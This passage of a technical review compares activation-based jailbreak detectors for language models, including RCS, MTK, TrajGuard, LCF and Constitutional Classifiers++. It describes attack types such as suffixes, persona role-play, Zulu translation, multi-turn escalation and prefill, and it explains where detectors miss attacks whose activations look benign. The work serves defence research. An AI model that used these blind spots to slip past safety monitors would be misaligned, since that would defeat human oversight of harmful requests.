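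Li and colleagues also list outlier exposure among the remedies that do not solve the basic problem, which is that distance from known data is not the probability of belonging to a different distribution. Hua and colleagues cite that argument in support of their contrastive detector, even though they describe it as a form of outlier exposure. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a jailbreak detector only has to recognise harmful prompts, not everything unfamiliar, and the defender has relevant examples of harmful prompts.

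### Representational Contrastive Scoring

Hua and colleagues' method, Representational Contrastive Scoring (RCS), is for models that take both images and text. It has three stages.

The first step is to choose a layer. Hua and colleagues ran 100 pairs of nearly identical benign and harmful prompts through the model and rated how well the last-token activations separated at each layer. The rating averages three measures: the width of the gap that a flat boundary can leave between the groups, how tightly each prompt clusters with its own group, and the distance between the group centres relative to the spread within the groups. The highest-rated layers were 14 to 16 of 32 in LLaVA and 20 to 22 of 28 in Qwen2.5-VL. The ratings correlated above 0.8 with how well detectors later performed at each layer. The pairs were not essential, since rating the layers with unpaired prompts also favoured layers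 between 16 and 20 in LLaVA.

Next, a small neural network $g$ compresses the 4,096 numbers of a LLaVA activation to 256. Hua and colleagues trained it with two penalties. One pulls prompts from the same dataset together and pushes prompts from different datasets at least a margin $m_d$ apart:

$$L_{\text{dataset}} = \sum_{d_i = d_j} \lVert g_i - g_j \rVert + \sum_{d_i \neq d_j} \max(0,\; m_d - \lVert g_i - g_j \rVert),$$

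where $g_i$ is the compressed activation of prompt $i$ and $d_i$ is its dataset. The other pushes the benign and harmful centres apart:

$$L_{\text{sep}} = \max(0,\; m_s - \lVert \mu_{\text{benign}} - \mu_{\text{harmful}} \rVert).$$

The second penalty has five times the weight of the first.

The dataset penalty trains the network to recognise where a prompt came from, which is the shortcut that Fomin tried to remove from probes, but Hua and colleagues argue that it preserves the structure of varied benign data. On LLaVA, removing the penalty lowered the AUROC of their Mahalanobis detector from 0.988 to 0.924 on test datasets that the network had not seen, so the penalty did more than help the network memorise its training sources.

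The last stage is the score. The Mahalanobis version fits a separate normal distribution to each training dataset, three benign and three harmful. If $D_M(z, d)$ is the Mahalanobis distance from the compressed activation $z$ to dataset $d$, the score is

$$s(z) = \min_{d \in \text{benign}} D_M(z, d) - \min_{d \in \text{harmful}} D_M(z, d).$$

A positive score means the prompt is closer to the nearest harmful dataset than to the nearest benign one. Taking the minimum distance lets a prompt count as benign if it resembles any one kind of benign prompt, even if it is far from the others.

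The nearest-neighbour version makes no assumption about the shape of the data. It scales every vector to length 1, then scores a prompt by its distance to the 50th-nearest benign example minus its distance to the 50th-nearest harmful one. Using the 50th neighbour instead of the first prevents a few mislabelled or odd examples from determining the score. Both versions add only about 4 to 5.5 percent to the time LLaVA takes to process a prompt.

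### How close the score comes to the ratio

For two normal distributions, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

$$\log \Lambda(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(D_B^2 - D_H^2\right) + c,$$

where $D_B$ and $D_H$ are the Mahalanobis distances to the benign and harmful means and $c$ depends only on the two spreads. RCS uses $D_B - D_H$ instead. Hua and colleagues call their score monotonically related to the true ratio, meaning that it would rank prompts in the same order. That is too strong. A prompt at distances of 10 and 9 has a score of 1, and a prompt at distances of 2 and 0 has a score of 2, but leaving out $c$, the log ratios are 9.5 and 2. The two formulas do agree on which distance is larger, so they make the same decisions at a threshold of zero, again apart from $c$. At the stricter thresholds that a real system would need, the lemma doesn't guarantee that this score is the best one.

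In the two-dimensional example, benign activations have a mean of (0, 0) and standard deviations of 3 and 1. Suppose harmful ones have a mean of (0, 4) and a standard deviation of 1 in both coordinates, and the detector flags prompts that score above zero.

| Prompt | Distance to benign | Distance to harmful | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: plain harmful request | 4.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 | Caught |
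| B: unfamiliar benign prompt | 4.00 | 12.65 | −8.65 | Cleared |
| C: subtle jailbreak | 1.41 | 4.24 | −2.83 | Missed |
| D: strange-looking jailbreak | 4.12 | 12.37 | −8.25 | Missed |

The comparison easily separates A from B, which the one-class detector could not do. However, it misses D, which the one-class detector caught. D is far from everything the defender has seen, but it is closer to the benign examples than to the harmful ones, so the comparison classifies it as benign.

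Adding jailbreaks like D to the harmful reference set brings back the false alarm on B. With a new harmful cluster centred on D, again with a standard deviation of 1, D scores 4.12 and is caught, but B is only 1 unit from the cluster's centre and scores 3. The defender then has to add benign prompts like B too. With a benign cluster of the same spread centred on B, D scores 1 and B scores −1, so both are classified correctly. The comparison therefore works where both reference sets cover the region a prompt falls in.

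### The direct comparison with a one-class detector

Hua and colleagues trained on 1,000 benign and 1,000 harmful prompts and tested on 1,000 benign prompts and 900 attacks, all from datasets or attack types absent from training. They built JailDAM's one-class autoencoder and a contrastive version, which adds a second autoencoder trained on harmful prompts and scores a prompt by the difference between the two reconstruction errors. The table compares these two with both RCS detectors at layer 16 of LLaVA. The RCS results are averages over 20 training runs.

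| Detector | AUROC | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailDAM, benign examples only | 0.789 | 70.6% | 27.1% |
| JailDAM with a harmful reference | 0.915 | 93.4% | 24.4% |
| RCS, nearest neighbours | 0.977 | 94.1% | 10.1% |
| RCS, Mahalanobis | 0.986 | 97.2% | 15.2% |

The first two rows are the clearest evidence for the contrastive idea, because only the harmful reference changes between them. At the chosen thresholds, the improvement came mainly from catching more attacks, and false alarms barely fell. The original JailDAM might have started from a higher score, though, because Hua and colleagues describe their version as an autoencoder that reconstructs CLIP vectors and don't mention the concept bank that Nian and colleagues used.

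The further rise to 0.986 could have several causes, since RCS also uses LLaVA's activations and a learned projection. The comparison doesn't include a one-class detector on LLaVA's activations, although that type of detector did very well on JailDAM's easier test. Hua and colleagues tested RCS without the projection, and the Mahalanobis version still had an AUROC of 0.950 on LLaVA. On a third model, InternVL3, removing the projection lowered that version's AUROC from 0.950 to 0.810.

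The training data included two kinds of attack from a collection called JailbreakV-28K, and the held-out type was FigStep, which puts the harmful request in a picture of text. FigStep made up only 150 of the 900 attacks in the test. Another 200 used adversarially altered images, and the remaining 550 were text prompts, including ordinary unsafe questions from XSTest. The AUROC pools all 900 attacks, so it doesn't show how well RCS handles the held-out type.

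The main weakness is false alarms. At an FPR of 15 percent, a detector flags about one benign prompt in seven. On Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, the average FPR ranged from about 16 to 25 percent across layers and versions. Results also varied from run to run. On LLaVA, the nearest-neighbour version's FPR averaged 10.1 percent but was 1.7 percent in its best run. Hua and colleagues attribute this variation to the small training set, which left the projection sensitive to its random starting point.

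Hua and colleagues chose the thresholds on data from the training datasets, balancing false positives against missed attacks. They suggest that a deployed system could use a stricter threshold, with an FPR below 1 percent, and still catch most attacks because the AUROC is high. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee this, so the TPR would have to be measured at a low FPR. The reported accuracies, around 90 percent, are also a poor guide to performance on real traffic, because they come from a nearly even mix of benign prompts and attacks, whereas real attacks are rare.

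In a smaller experiment, Hua and colleagues replaced the dataset labels with automatically found clusters and varied the number of benign and harmful clusters. Eight benign clusters and one harmful cluster worked best, raising accuracy on LLaVA from 90.9 to 92.2 percent. Hua and colleagues kept the original design because choosing the clusters by test performance would have been unfair. The gain is small, but it fits the idea that benign prompts are more varied than harmful ones and need a more detailed model, which suggests that extra benign data would help most.

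### Learning a new attack from a few examples

Hua and colleagues then tested RCS on multi-turn jailbreaks from SafeMTData. These conversations begin with innocent-looking requests and become more harmful step by step. Both versions of RCS failed when the training data contained no such conversations, and they report an accuracy of 11.2 percent on these attacks. Adding 5 to 10 examples to the training data greatly improved detection, and RCS still performed well on the original datasets. Each test used 100 conversations and five runs.

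The lemma gives reason to expect this failure. The detectors still had their harmful reference examples, but the conversations they missed were closer to the benign examples. A one-class detector would probably have missed them too, for the same reason.

The quick recovery is more surprising. By default, the nearest-neighbour version uses the 50th-nearest harmful example. With only five new examples, that neighbour must come from an older attack, so storing the new examples can't by itself explain the improvement. Retraining the projection with them probably moved multi-turn attacks closer to the other harmful prompts.

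Hua and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for the Mahalanobis version. To estimate the score to within $\varepsilon$ with probability $1 - \delta$, the number of examples needed for each of $K$ harmful clusters is

$$n \geq C\, \frac{r + 1}{\varepsilon^2} \log\frac{2K}{\delta},$$

where $r$ is roughly the number of directions in which the cluster varies and $C$ is an unknown constant. If the projection squeezes a new attack into a few directions, a few examples suffice. With $r = 2$, $\varepsilon = 0.5$, one cluster and 95 percent confidence, the bound is about $44C$. Hua and colleagues then infer from their experiment that $C$ is between 0.1 and 0.3, which gives roughly the 5 to 15 examples they observed. The formula therefore explains why fewer directions mean fewer examples, but it didn't predict the number. They also only sketch the proof.

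A simpler explanation is that the detectors learned to recognise the multi-turn format. The benign test prompts came from XSTest, FigTxt (a text set) and VizWiz (questions about photographs). None of these is a collection of long conversations, so a detector could do well on this test by treating every gradual multi-turn conversation as an attack. Testing the detectors on harmless conversations that develop in the same way would check this. If the result held, it would be useful in practice, because a defender could respond to a new attack after seeing a handful of examples.

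### Tests on text

RCS was designed for models that handle images, and half of its training attacks came from an image-and-text collection. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) reran the nearest-neighbour version of RCS on three small vision-language models and reported results for text inputs separately. Those results are the closest available to a text-only replication, but *SALLIE* used different training data and included prompt injections as well as jailbreaks among the attacks.

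Azov and colleagues also tested their own contrastive detector, SALLIE, which has no learned projection. At each layer, it finds the reference examples nearest to the prompt and calculates the share that are malicious, then averages these shares over a range of layers. For both detectors, they chose thresholds that gave an FPR of at most 0.1 percent on a validation set. The table shows the results on the text test set, which has 313 jailbreaks and 600 benign prompts.

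| Model | RCS: jailbreaks caught | RCS: FPR | SALLIE: jailbreaks caught | SALLIE: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 83% | 32% | 61% | 0.5% |
| Gemma-3 | 69% | 4% | 80% | 6% |
| SmolVLM2 | 4% | 7% | 70% | 0.2% |

RCS's false positive rate was at least 40 times its target on every model, and SALLIE's was 60 times its target on Gemma-3. The validation set is a likely cause, because more than 98 percent of its benign text consisted of exam questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, while the benign test prompts were reading questions, general instructions and hotel reviews. A contrastive detector can still wrongly flag unfamiliar benign prompts if the defender sets its threshold on a narrow sample.

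The RCS figures are averages over three training runs, which differed widely. On Gemma-3, the F1 score for text, which combines precision with the share of attacks caught, was 0.94 and 0.95 in two runs but 0.32 in the third. Hua and colleagues had expected more training data to reduce this variation, but it remained when Azov and colleagues trained the projection on several times as much data.

Azov and colleagues also tried EEG-Defender's score on Vicuna-7B, a text-only model. This even simpler method compares a prompt's activation at each layer with the average benign activation and the average attack activation. It flagged 77 percent of benign text prompts but only 18 percent of the jailbreaks. They calculated the averages from the same validation set, so the benign average mostly represented exam questions. Hotel reviews and general instructions may well have been closer to the attack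 average as a result.

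## Detectors that follow a prompt across layers and tokens

Most of the detectors described so far score a prompt by its activation at one token and one layer, usually the last token at a middle layer. If a jailbreak's activation looks ordinary there, both one-class detectors and harmful-region classifiers will miss it, and a better scoring rule won't help much.

A probe's score can fall sharply between two positions in the same prompt. For the jailbreaks that Doda's probe missed on Llama, the highest score over the tokens of the original request averaged 0.998, but the score at the last token averaged 0.174. For plain harmful requests, the last-token score stayed high, averaging 0.93 on one dataset and 0.98 on another.

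The early signal is less clear than these figures suggest. The probe's highest score at any token also averaged 0.998 on harmless XSTest questions, perhaps because Doda trained it only on last tokens.

Choosing the right layer is just as hard. *EEG-Defender* and *JailbreakScope* give nearly opposite accounts of the layers at which jailbreaks resemble harmful prompts. Zhang and colleagues argue that the most informative layers differ between models, and even between prompts to the same model.

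### Ranking neighbours at every layer

Their detector, Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), avoids the choice by using the last-token activation at every layer. It compares the new prompt's activations with those the defender has stored for 800 benign and 800 harmful prompts. The benign half consists of 600 ordinary instructions and 200 safety-adjacent prompts that the model did not refuse. The harmful half contains plain requests and no jailbreaks.

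At each layer, MTK sorts all 1,600 bank prompts by their distance from the new prompt and finds the ranks of the ten nearest benign ones. Let $h_j$ be the number of harmful prompts that lie closer than the $j$-th nearest benign prompt. That benign prompt then has rank $j + h_j$, and the average over the ten is

$$r_\ell = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}(j + h_j) = 5.5 + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} h_j.$$

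The average is 5.5 if the ten closest bank prompts are all benign, and 805.5 if every harmful prompt is closer than any benign one. A model with 32 layers gives each prompt a sequence of 32 averages.

An isolation forest then trains on these sequences from benign prompts and flags unusual ones. This last stage is a one-class detector because it never trains on a harmful prompt's sequence, but its input depends entirely on the harmful examples in the bank. Without them, every $h_j$ would be zero, and every prompt would get the value 5.5 at every layer. MTK needs no jailbreaks for training, but it assumes that a wrapped request still lies near plain harmful ones at some layer.

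The following invented example has six layers and a bank of only four benign and four harmful prompts. It uses the rank of the single nearest benign prompt, which can range from 1 to 5.

| Prompt | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jailbreak | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Plain harmful | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

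At layer 4, three harmful prompts are closer to the jailbreak than any benign one, so the nearest benign prompt has rank 4. By layer 6 the jailbreak has the same rank as the benign prompt, so a detector using only that layer would miss it. If the benign training prompts rarely have ranks above 2, the jailbreak's values at layers 3 and 4 put it among the few benign prompts at the upper edge, where the forest needs few splits to isolate it. Layer 4 alone would have been enough here, but another jailbreak's rank might peak at layer 2.

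Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in AutoDAN prompts, which were closer to the harmful examples at around layers 16 to 20, then moved towards the benign ones after about layer 22.

Ranks can be compared across layers without rescaling, even when typical distances differ a lot between layers. However, they discard how far away the neighbours are. In the two-dimensional example from earlier sections, jailbreak D was far from every known prompt but closer to the benign ones than the harmful ones, so its benign neighbours would rank first, as they do for an ordinary question. MTK would miss D unless it moved towards the harmful examples at some other layer. The unfamiliar benign prompt B would pass for the same reason, which is an advantage over ordinary outlier detection.

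### Which parts of the method matter

MTK's average AUROC over ten attacks was between 0.92 and 0.95 on each of four models. Zhang and colleagues then tested variants of the design on Llama-2-7B. The table shows results averaged over AutoDAN, GCG and DrAttack, an attack that splits a request into fragments and has the model reassemble them.

| Bank prompts per class | Anomaly detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
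| 200 | Isolation forest | 0.838 |
| 800 (default) | Isolation forest | 0.938 |
| 1,200 | Isolation forest | 0.912 |
| 1,600 | Isolation forest | 0.906 |
| 800 | One-class SVM | 0.878 |
| 800 | PCA | 0.814 |

The AUROC fell beyond 800 prompts, although Zhang and colleagues describe the gains there as marginal. Replacing the isolation forest with PCA lowered performance by 12 points, even though they call the results consistent across anomaly detectors. In Johnston and colleagues' tests on quirky models, by contrast, the choice of algorithm made little difference.

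Performance also depended on the contents of the bank. When the bank used one benign and one harmful source at a time, AUROC averaged 0.880 over the combinations tried. Harmful prompts from SafeRLHF gave 0.929 when paired with benign prompts from Dolly, but 0.818 with those from UltraChat.

The default bank size, anomaly detector, distance measure and ratio of benign to harmful prompts each performed best among the settings tried. The attacks used in these comparisons also appear in the main results, so those results may slightly overstate performance.

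Using all layers worked best on both Llama-2 and Llama-3. Layers 16 to 31 alone did better than layers 0 to 15, which is expected if jailbreaks come closest to the harmful examples at around layers 16 to 20. Dropping the shallow half roughly halves the detector's computation and still gives competitive accuracy. The full bank holds 51,200 activations across 32 layers, each with 4,096 numbers. That is about 210 million numbers in total, which isn't large relative to these models.

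### Scores along the tokens of a prompt

MTK still uses only the last token, so it can't catch a request whose signal has faded there at every layer. Scoring every token and keeping the highest score could catch such requests, but it made Doda's probes flag every XSTest question as well as every jailbreak. A stricter threshold would probably not have helped, because the harmless questions' highest scores were close to 1 on Llama.

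A maximum can work better if the probe is designed for it. Kramár and colleagues developed a probe called MultiMax for long prompts, in which an average over all tokens can dilute a short harmful passage. It passes each token's activation through a small neural network to get a vector $y_j$, and computes

$$f = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_j \, v_h^\top y_j,$$

where each $v_h$ is a learned set of weights. Each of the $H$ "heads" can therefore pick out a different token.

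They also tried taking the highest average over any run of consecutive tokens. Suppose a prompt has 2,000 tokens, of which 20 form a harmful request and score 4 each, while the rest score −1. The average over the whole prompt is −0.95, which looks harmless, but the highest average over 20 consecutive tokens is 4. If a harmless prompt has one stray token that scores 6 and the rest score −1, its highest single score is 6, but its highest 20-token average is −0.65.

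Doda instead modelled the whole sequence of activations. The method first reduces each token's activation to 64 numbers with PCA. It then fits two hidden Markov models, one to plain harmful prompts and one to benign prompts. Each model treats a prompt as a sequence that switches between two unobserved states, with a separate normal distribution of activations for each state. For a new prompt of $T$ tokens, the score is

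$$s = \frac{\log L_H - \log L_B}{T},$$

where $L_H$ and $L_B$ are the likelihoods of the whole sequence under the harmful and the benign model. The score is therefore the logarithm of the likelihood ratio from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, applied to a sequence and divided by its length. Doda chose the threshold using only plain training prompts.

| Model | Jailbreaks caught | Last-token misses recovered | XSTest questions flagged |
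|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.1% | 236 of 250 | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.0% | 106 of 118 | 15.0% |
| OLMo3-7B | 97.0% | 310 of 328 | 6.0% |

The sequence score caught more jailbreaks than the last-token probe on every model and flagged fewer than half as many harmless questions. Part of the gain may come from using different directions in activation space rather than from following the tokens in order. The 64 PCA directions captured 11 to 34 percent of the squared difference between missed jailbreaks and benign prompts, while the probe's 64 directions captured at most 3.5 percent.

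The test also doesn't show whether the score detects the request or the template around it. Every jailbreak used a template and none of the XSTest questions did, so a detector that responded to long, elaborate instructions would have done well. Within each set of prompts, the correlation between length and score ranged from about zero to 0.48, so length alone probably doesn't explain the result. Testing harmless requests in the same templates would be a better check. Doda presents the method as a diagnostic and doesn't recommend deploying it.

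*What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler quantity, the entropy (uncertainty) of next-token predictions from earlier layers. Like HiddenDetect, it used the unembedding matrix to get these predictions. It then counted how often entropy fell from one token to the next. On Llama and Qwen, entropy fell more consistently in harmful prompts, while on Gemma it tended to rise.

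About two thirds of the way through the layers, this count separated harmful from benign prompts with an average AUROC of 0.94 on Llama and Qwen and 0.76 on Gemma. At Gemma's final layer it was only 0.57, so the signal faded here too. But the harmful prompts were all plain requests, and AUROC fell below 0.5 when the benign prompts were safety-adjacent. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the signal reflects how a prompt is put together more than whether it is harmful.

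### Reading activations during the answer

A detector can also keep checking activations after the prompt ends, while the model writes its answer. Chua and colleagues found that the harm signal of several jailbreaks returned at this stage. *TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar pattern on several models. The activations of jailbreaks often overlapped with those of benign prompts at the end of the prompt, but moved towards the harmful region during the answer. This happened almost immediately on Vicuna but took more than 37 tokens on Llama-2.

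A plausible reason for the shift is that the model can't give useful instructions without representing what they are about, even if the prompt hides the request in a cipher or a story.

TrajGuard's basic score is contrastive. For each new token, at each of eight layers, it takes the Mahalanobis distance to a benign reference set minus the distance to a harmful one. The references come from 8,000 benign and 10,000 harmful instructions, though Liu and colleagues used a separate set of jailbreaks to choose the layers. The detector smooths the scores over the last eight tokens, averages them across layers to get $\bar r_t$, and updates a running score:

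$$p_t = 0.8\,p_{t-1} + 0.2\,\bar r_t.$$

If the running score stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, the system pauses the answer. A judge, by default the same model with a special instruction, then decides whether the text so far is safe. If it is, the system resets the running score to zero and continues the answer.

Smoothing and waiting are necessary because every token is another chance for a false alarm. If each token had an independent 0.01 percent chance of raising one, about 5 percent of 500-token answers would be interrupted. On Vicuna, Liu and colleagues varied the number of consecutive high scores required. The false alarms in the table do not include harmless prompts that the model refused anyway.

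| High scores required in a row | Attacks that still succeeded | Added false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 8.9% |
| 3 (default) | 5% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 10% | 0.8% |

The full system cut the average success rate of twelve attacks from 52–75 percent, depending on the model, to 2–10 percent. Much of its precision comes from the judge. Without the judge, the activation score raised the false alarm rate by 18.4 percentage points on a mix of XSTest questions and ordinary instructions, although Liu and colleagues had set the threshold to aim for at most 0.5 percent. Calling the judge every 40 tokens, without the activation score, gave the same false alarm rate as the full system but added about 750 milliseconds per answer instead of 190. The activation score therefore mainly saves time by triggering the judge only when it is needed.

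The other drawback is that the model has already written part of the answer by the time the detector stops it. TrajGuard typically stopped an attack after 18 to 33 tokens, but took about 86 for DeepInception's nested stories. A system that streams its answers would have shown that text to the user, unless it delayed its output for all users.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a linear probe for the same kind of screening at Anthropic. The probe scores each token of the conversation from the activations at all layers, and passes suspicious conversations to a separate classifier. In a month-long trial, it passed on about 5.5 percent of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Scoring the answer as well as the prompt helps detect attacks that scatter a question across fragments of code, because the question often becomes recognisable when the model reassembles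 it.

Training such a probe is awkward, because each label applies to a whole conversation. Suppose two conversations have the same harmless opening, and only one later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of one half throughout the opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead average the scores over 16 tokens to get $\bar z_t$ and weight each position's error by

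$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}}}.$$

A position that scores 3 then counts about 1,100 times as much as one that scores −4, so the probe can score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless conversation, the same weights heavily penalise any confident alarm. Removing either the averaging or the weighting made the probe worse, as did using fewer layers.

Stopping an answer earlier exposes less of it. Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, proposed a probe for prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the opening of the model's answer. After the model generates five tokens of its own, the system averages their activations and uses a logistic probe to determine whether to replace the answer with a refusal. In November 2026, however, Mitra added a note saying that errors in the evaluation code left the paper's empirical results unsupported,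 including the probe's reported success and the finding that prompt-based defences cannot detect prefill attacks.

Mitra maintains that a theoretical argument in the paper still stands. The argument is that a defence which acts only when an activation at one layer lies outside a benign reference region will miss any attack whose activation lies inside it. This is true almost by definition. It also applies to defences that check every token of the answer, so it doesn't show that later tokens are more informative. Only experiments can show whether prefill attacks land in the benign region. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, a harm probe on a small Qwen model still gave prefilled requests nearly the same high scores as refused ones.

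## Results on suffixes, role-play and obfuscated prompts

Suffixes, role-play and obfuscation change a prompt in different ways, so a detector that catches one kind of attack may miss another. Most tests so far have used attacks designed to get past the model's refusals but not to evade a detector.

### Three detectors on the same attacks

Zhang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing eight detectors against ten attacks on four models. The table shows AUROCs for three of the detectors on five of the attacks. MTK follows a prompt's nearest neighbours across layers, and HiddenDetect measures similarity to the model's refusal words. HSF, a harmful-region classifier, joins the final-layer activations of the last few tokens and passes them to a small neural network, which estimates the probability that the prompt is a jailbreak.

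GCG is the suffix attack. The in-the-wild prompts are prompts people shared online, many of which give the model a persona such as DAN. PAP rewrites a request using persuasion techniques such as appeals to authority. DrAttack splits the request into fragments, and the last attack translates it into Zulu.

| Attack | Llama-2: MTK | Llama-2: HiddenDetect | Llama-2: HSF | Llama-3: MTK | Llama-3: HiddenDetect | Llama-3: HSF |
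|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 0.929 | 0.786 | 0.702 | 0.981 | 0.610 | 0.651 |
| In-the-wild | 0.924 | 0.673 | 0.876 | 0.909 | 0.501 | 0.739 |
| PAP | 0.944 | 0.432 | 0.695 | 0.891 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| DrAttack | 0.959 | 0.763 | 0.929 | 0.968 | 0.530 | 0.840 |
| Zulu | 0.922 | 0.921 | 0.448 | 0.949 | 0.524 | 0.216 |

MTK did best in every row, and its scores varied little, while those of the other two methods varied widely. On Llama-2, for example, HiddenDetect scored 0.921 on Zulu prompts but 0.432 on persuasion.

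An AUROC below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank attacks as safer than benign prompts. HSF's 0.216 on Llama-3 means a random Zulu attack scored as more harmful than a random benign prompt in only about 22 percent of pairs. Reversing the score would raise this AUROC to 0.784 but lower the AUROC on DrAttack from 0.840 to 0.160, so the defender would have to know which attack was coming.

The most extreme case is SAA, which combines a hand-written template with a suffix found by random search. On Llama-3, HSF had an AUROC of 0.002 and HiddenDetect 0.088, so both methods rated almost every attack as safer than almost every benign prompt. On Vicuna, HSF scored 0.976 on the same attack, above MTK's 0.835.

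The choice of benign prompts may explain some of these reversals. The benign prompts came from ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot prompts, and from OR-Bench, whose safety-adjacent prompts contain alarming English words. A classifier could easily score the OR-Bench prompts higher than a Zulu sentence whose meaning the model only partly captures.

Zhang and colleagues tested their own method, and the data may have favoured it. Only the ordinary benign prompts came from different datasets in the reference bank and the test set, although they say that all the prompts did. The bank includes safety-adjacent prompts from OR-Bench and harmful requests from AdvBench, which is also the source of every attack. The AdvBench overlap probably mattered little, because AUROC on Llama-2 averaged 0.885 when all the harmful examples in the bank came from AdvBench and 0.884 when they came from SafeRLHF.

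The attacks and the benign prompts came from different sources, so the detectors may have been partly distinguishing datasets. The models are also old and small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

The comparison also lacks a plain one-class detector fitted only to benign activations, so it can't show whether MTK's advantage comes from its harmful examples, its use of every layer or its outlier test.

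### A one-class detector on similar attacks

Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, come close to supplying the missing baseline. Their detector, LCF, measures how much the last-token activation changes from one layer to the next. If $h_l$ is the activation at layer $l$, the score for that layer is

$$s_l = \left\lVert \frac{(h_{l+1} - h_l) - \mu_l}{\sigma_l} \right\rVert,$$

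where $\mu_l$ and $\sigma_l$ are the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate's change among benign prompts. This is a Mahalanobis distance that treats the coordinates as independent, which avoids estimating millions of covariances. LCF then combines the scores from all layers into a second Mahalanobis distance. It needs only 200 benign instructions and no examples of harm.

Min and colleagues tested it on GCG suffixes, DAN prompts and a softer kind of role-play that asks the model to comply for a "creative exercise". As a control, they also tested harmful requests with no jailbreak added. The table shows the AUROCs.

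| Prompts | Llama-3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma-2 9B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG suffixes | 0.864 | 0.912 | 0.976 | 0.972 |
| DAN | 0.927 | 0.955 | 1.000 | 0.988 |
| Softer role-play | 0.896 | 0.968 | 0.923 | 0.979 |
| Plain harmful requests | 0.647 | 0.805 | 0.842 | 0.937 |

On every model, the wrapped attacks were easier to detect than the plain requests. Doda found the opposite for a harmful-region classifier trained on plain requests. A wrapper makes a request more unusual, which helps outlier detection, but it can also move the request away from a classifier's training examples.

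The layers where prompts deviated most from normal fit this account. These were layers 0 to 5 for GCG and DAN prompts, 3 to 12 for softer role-play, and 12 to 23 for plain harmful requests. Min and colleagues associate the early layers with unusual token patterns and the middle layers with meaning, so LCF seems to detect jailbreaks mainly by their form.

They also ran LLMScan, a supervised detector that measures how the model's output and attention change when a layer is skipped or a token is replaced. Its AUROC was at least 0.98 in every case, including plain requests. They trained a separate LLMScan classifier for each attack on each model and tested it on more prompts of the same kind. These scores therefore show how well a defender can detect a known attack, whereas LCF was built without any attack examples.

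LCF's false alarms are a serious weakness. Min and colleagues aimed for a false positive rate of 10 percent and got 13 to 22 percent, depending on the model.

### Suffixes

A GCG suffix is usually a string of tokens that rarely occur together, because the search that produces it doesn't select for readable text. Ordinary prompts contain few such strings, so the model's activations become unusual almost as soon as it starts processing the suffix. An outlier detector should be good at catching these suffixes, at least until an attacker also optimises them to look normal.

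Suffix attacks should be harder to detect with a harmful-region classifier than with an outlier detector. The suffix leaves the request in plain English, but the classifier usually uses the activation at the last token, which comes after the suffix. Lin and colleagues found that successful suffixes move this activation about halfway towards those of harmless prompts.

LCF flagged between 65.5 percent (Llama-3) and 99 percent (Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 14B) of GCG prompts. On Llama-3 it flagged only 27 percent of the plain requests, so the suffix more than doubled the chance of detection. HSF's AUROC averaged 0.67 on GCG and 0.90 on DrAttack over Zhang and colleagues' four models. But LLMScan's AUROC on GCG was at least 0.99, so a classifier can recognise suffixes well after training on them.

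HiddenDetect averaged 0.84 on GCG, ranging from 0.61 on Llama-3 to 0.99 on Mistral. It measures refusal, so its performance depends on how much refusal remains despite the suffix, which differs between models.

Zhang and colleagues also report how many GCG attacks each detector caught at fixed false positive rates.

| Detector | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 19% | 74% | 93% |
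| HiddenDetect | 3% | 52% | 83% |
| HSF | 12% | 19% | 31% |

These figures can't all come from the same test as the Llama-2 AUROCs. HiddenDetect's TPRs, including 88 percent at a 10 percent FPR, imply an AUROC of at least 0.86, but its AUROC on Llama-2 was 0.786, so the model or the benign prompts must have been different. In Tehabsim and colleagues' test on other suffixes, MTK had a similar AUROC on Llama-2 but caught far fewer attacks at an FPR of about 5 percent. A detector's performance on suffixes can evidently depend a lot on which suffixes and benign prompts the researchers use.

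In Lin and colleagues' experiment, failed GCG prompts stayed closer to plain harmful requests than successful ones did, so they should be easier for a harmful-region classifier to detect. A test that includes many failed attacks could therefore overstate how well the classifier detects successful ones. Mitra recommends also reporting the detection rate for only the attacks that produce an answer a judge rates as harmful.

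AutoDAN's automated search evolves fluent prompts, which lack the most obvious clue, unreadable text. In *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested a perplexity filter on attacks against six older models. The filter's AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.82 on AutoDAN, but only about 0.5 on hand-written jailbreaks such as personas. On unreadable GCG suffixes, the filter did slightly better than their own detector.

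Chen and colleagues' detector uses the model's confidence in the first word of its answer, on the theory that jailbreaks leave the model unsure how to respond. AutoDAN can have the opposite effect, because it searches for prompts that make a particular opening very likely. Even after the probabilities were rescaled to correct for overconfidence, the score's AUROC on Vicuna-13B was 0.047, which means the model was almost always more confident on attacks than on benign prompts. On Llama-2-13B, the same score had an AUROC of 0.890.

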